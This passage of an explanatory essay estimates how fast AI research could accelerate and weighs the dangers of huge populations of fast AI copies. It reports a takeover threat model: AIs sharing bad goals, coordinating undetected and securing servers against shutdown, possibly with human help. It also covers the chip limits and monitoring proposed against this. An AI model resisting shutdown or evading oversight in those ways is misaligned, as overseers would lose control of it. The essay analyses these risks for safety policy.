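Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was doubtful that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. According to the paper, the staff's figure is too high. The figure also describes their own work more than the company's total research effort, much of which consists of running experiments. If the true gain is twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey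 of technical workers, each point has raised productivity by only about 4%.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year. Using that rate in the formula, with everything else the same, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research resources may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the most recent points may have been worth more.

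In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also find none of the reasons to expect it to fizzle out convincing. The result is therefore weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun, and it provides little evidence about whether one will begin in the next few years.

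An acceleration might also be narrow. Agents could keep getting better at optimising code and training methods, where a computer can score the results, without improving as much at the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking. Some algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs, so their benefits would run out if the stock of chips stopped growing. But a narrow system could still discover a general improvement, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

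### How the dangers differ

A very large number of AI copies would give whoever controlled them more skilled labour than any company or army has. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would outnumber US active and reserve forces by more than 100 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could become a large difference in power between companies or countries.

Copies can also fail together. Suppose a million employees each have an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any day. Their employer can expect about 100 such mistakes a day and can set up checks to catch them. If a million copies share a flaw that appears on one day in 10,000, the average number of mistakes per day is the same, but the employer sees none for years and then a million at once. Copies can share bad goals in the same way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 project, told Luisa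 Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a few models in a million copies, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

Speed mainly reduces the time people have to react. A copy running at 50 times human speed does more than eight hours of human work while a supervisor spends ten minutes deciding whether to stop it. The operator can make it wait for approval, but that gives up much of the benefit of its speed. If AI research accelerates, new generations of models could arrive before companies and governments have adapted their safeguards to earlier ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that fully self-improving AI might increase the risk of humans losing control, and that securing and monitoring such systems would become much more important.

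Large populations of AI copies and very fast AIs both need a lot of chips, which governments can count and operators can switch off. This makes them easier to control than a danger that needs no special equipment. Karnofsky accepts that needing chips would make a takeover harder, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He thinks a large population of AIs could probably secure some servers against shutdown, perhaps with human help. He also expects businesses to be using AI throughout the economy by then, so switching off the chips would stop a great deal of ordinary work. His reply assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs can coordinate without being caught, which a sceptic can reasonably doubt.

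A limit on chips also gets weaker over time, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Eth and Davidson expect rules based on computing power to go out of date even faster during a software explosion. They recommend that trusted outsiders monitor how fast companies' software is improving, and that companies test whether new models can automate AI research. Companies could also promise to keep software progress below a set speed, such as five times its recent pace, unless they have strong security and outside oversight. Chip limits would be even less effective against a much smarter model, which might do as much harm with a few thousand copies as a human-level one could with millions.
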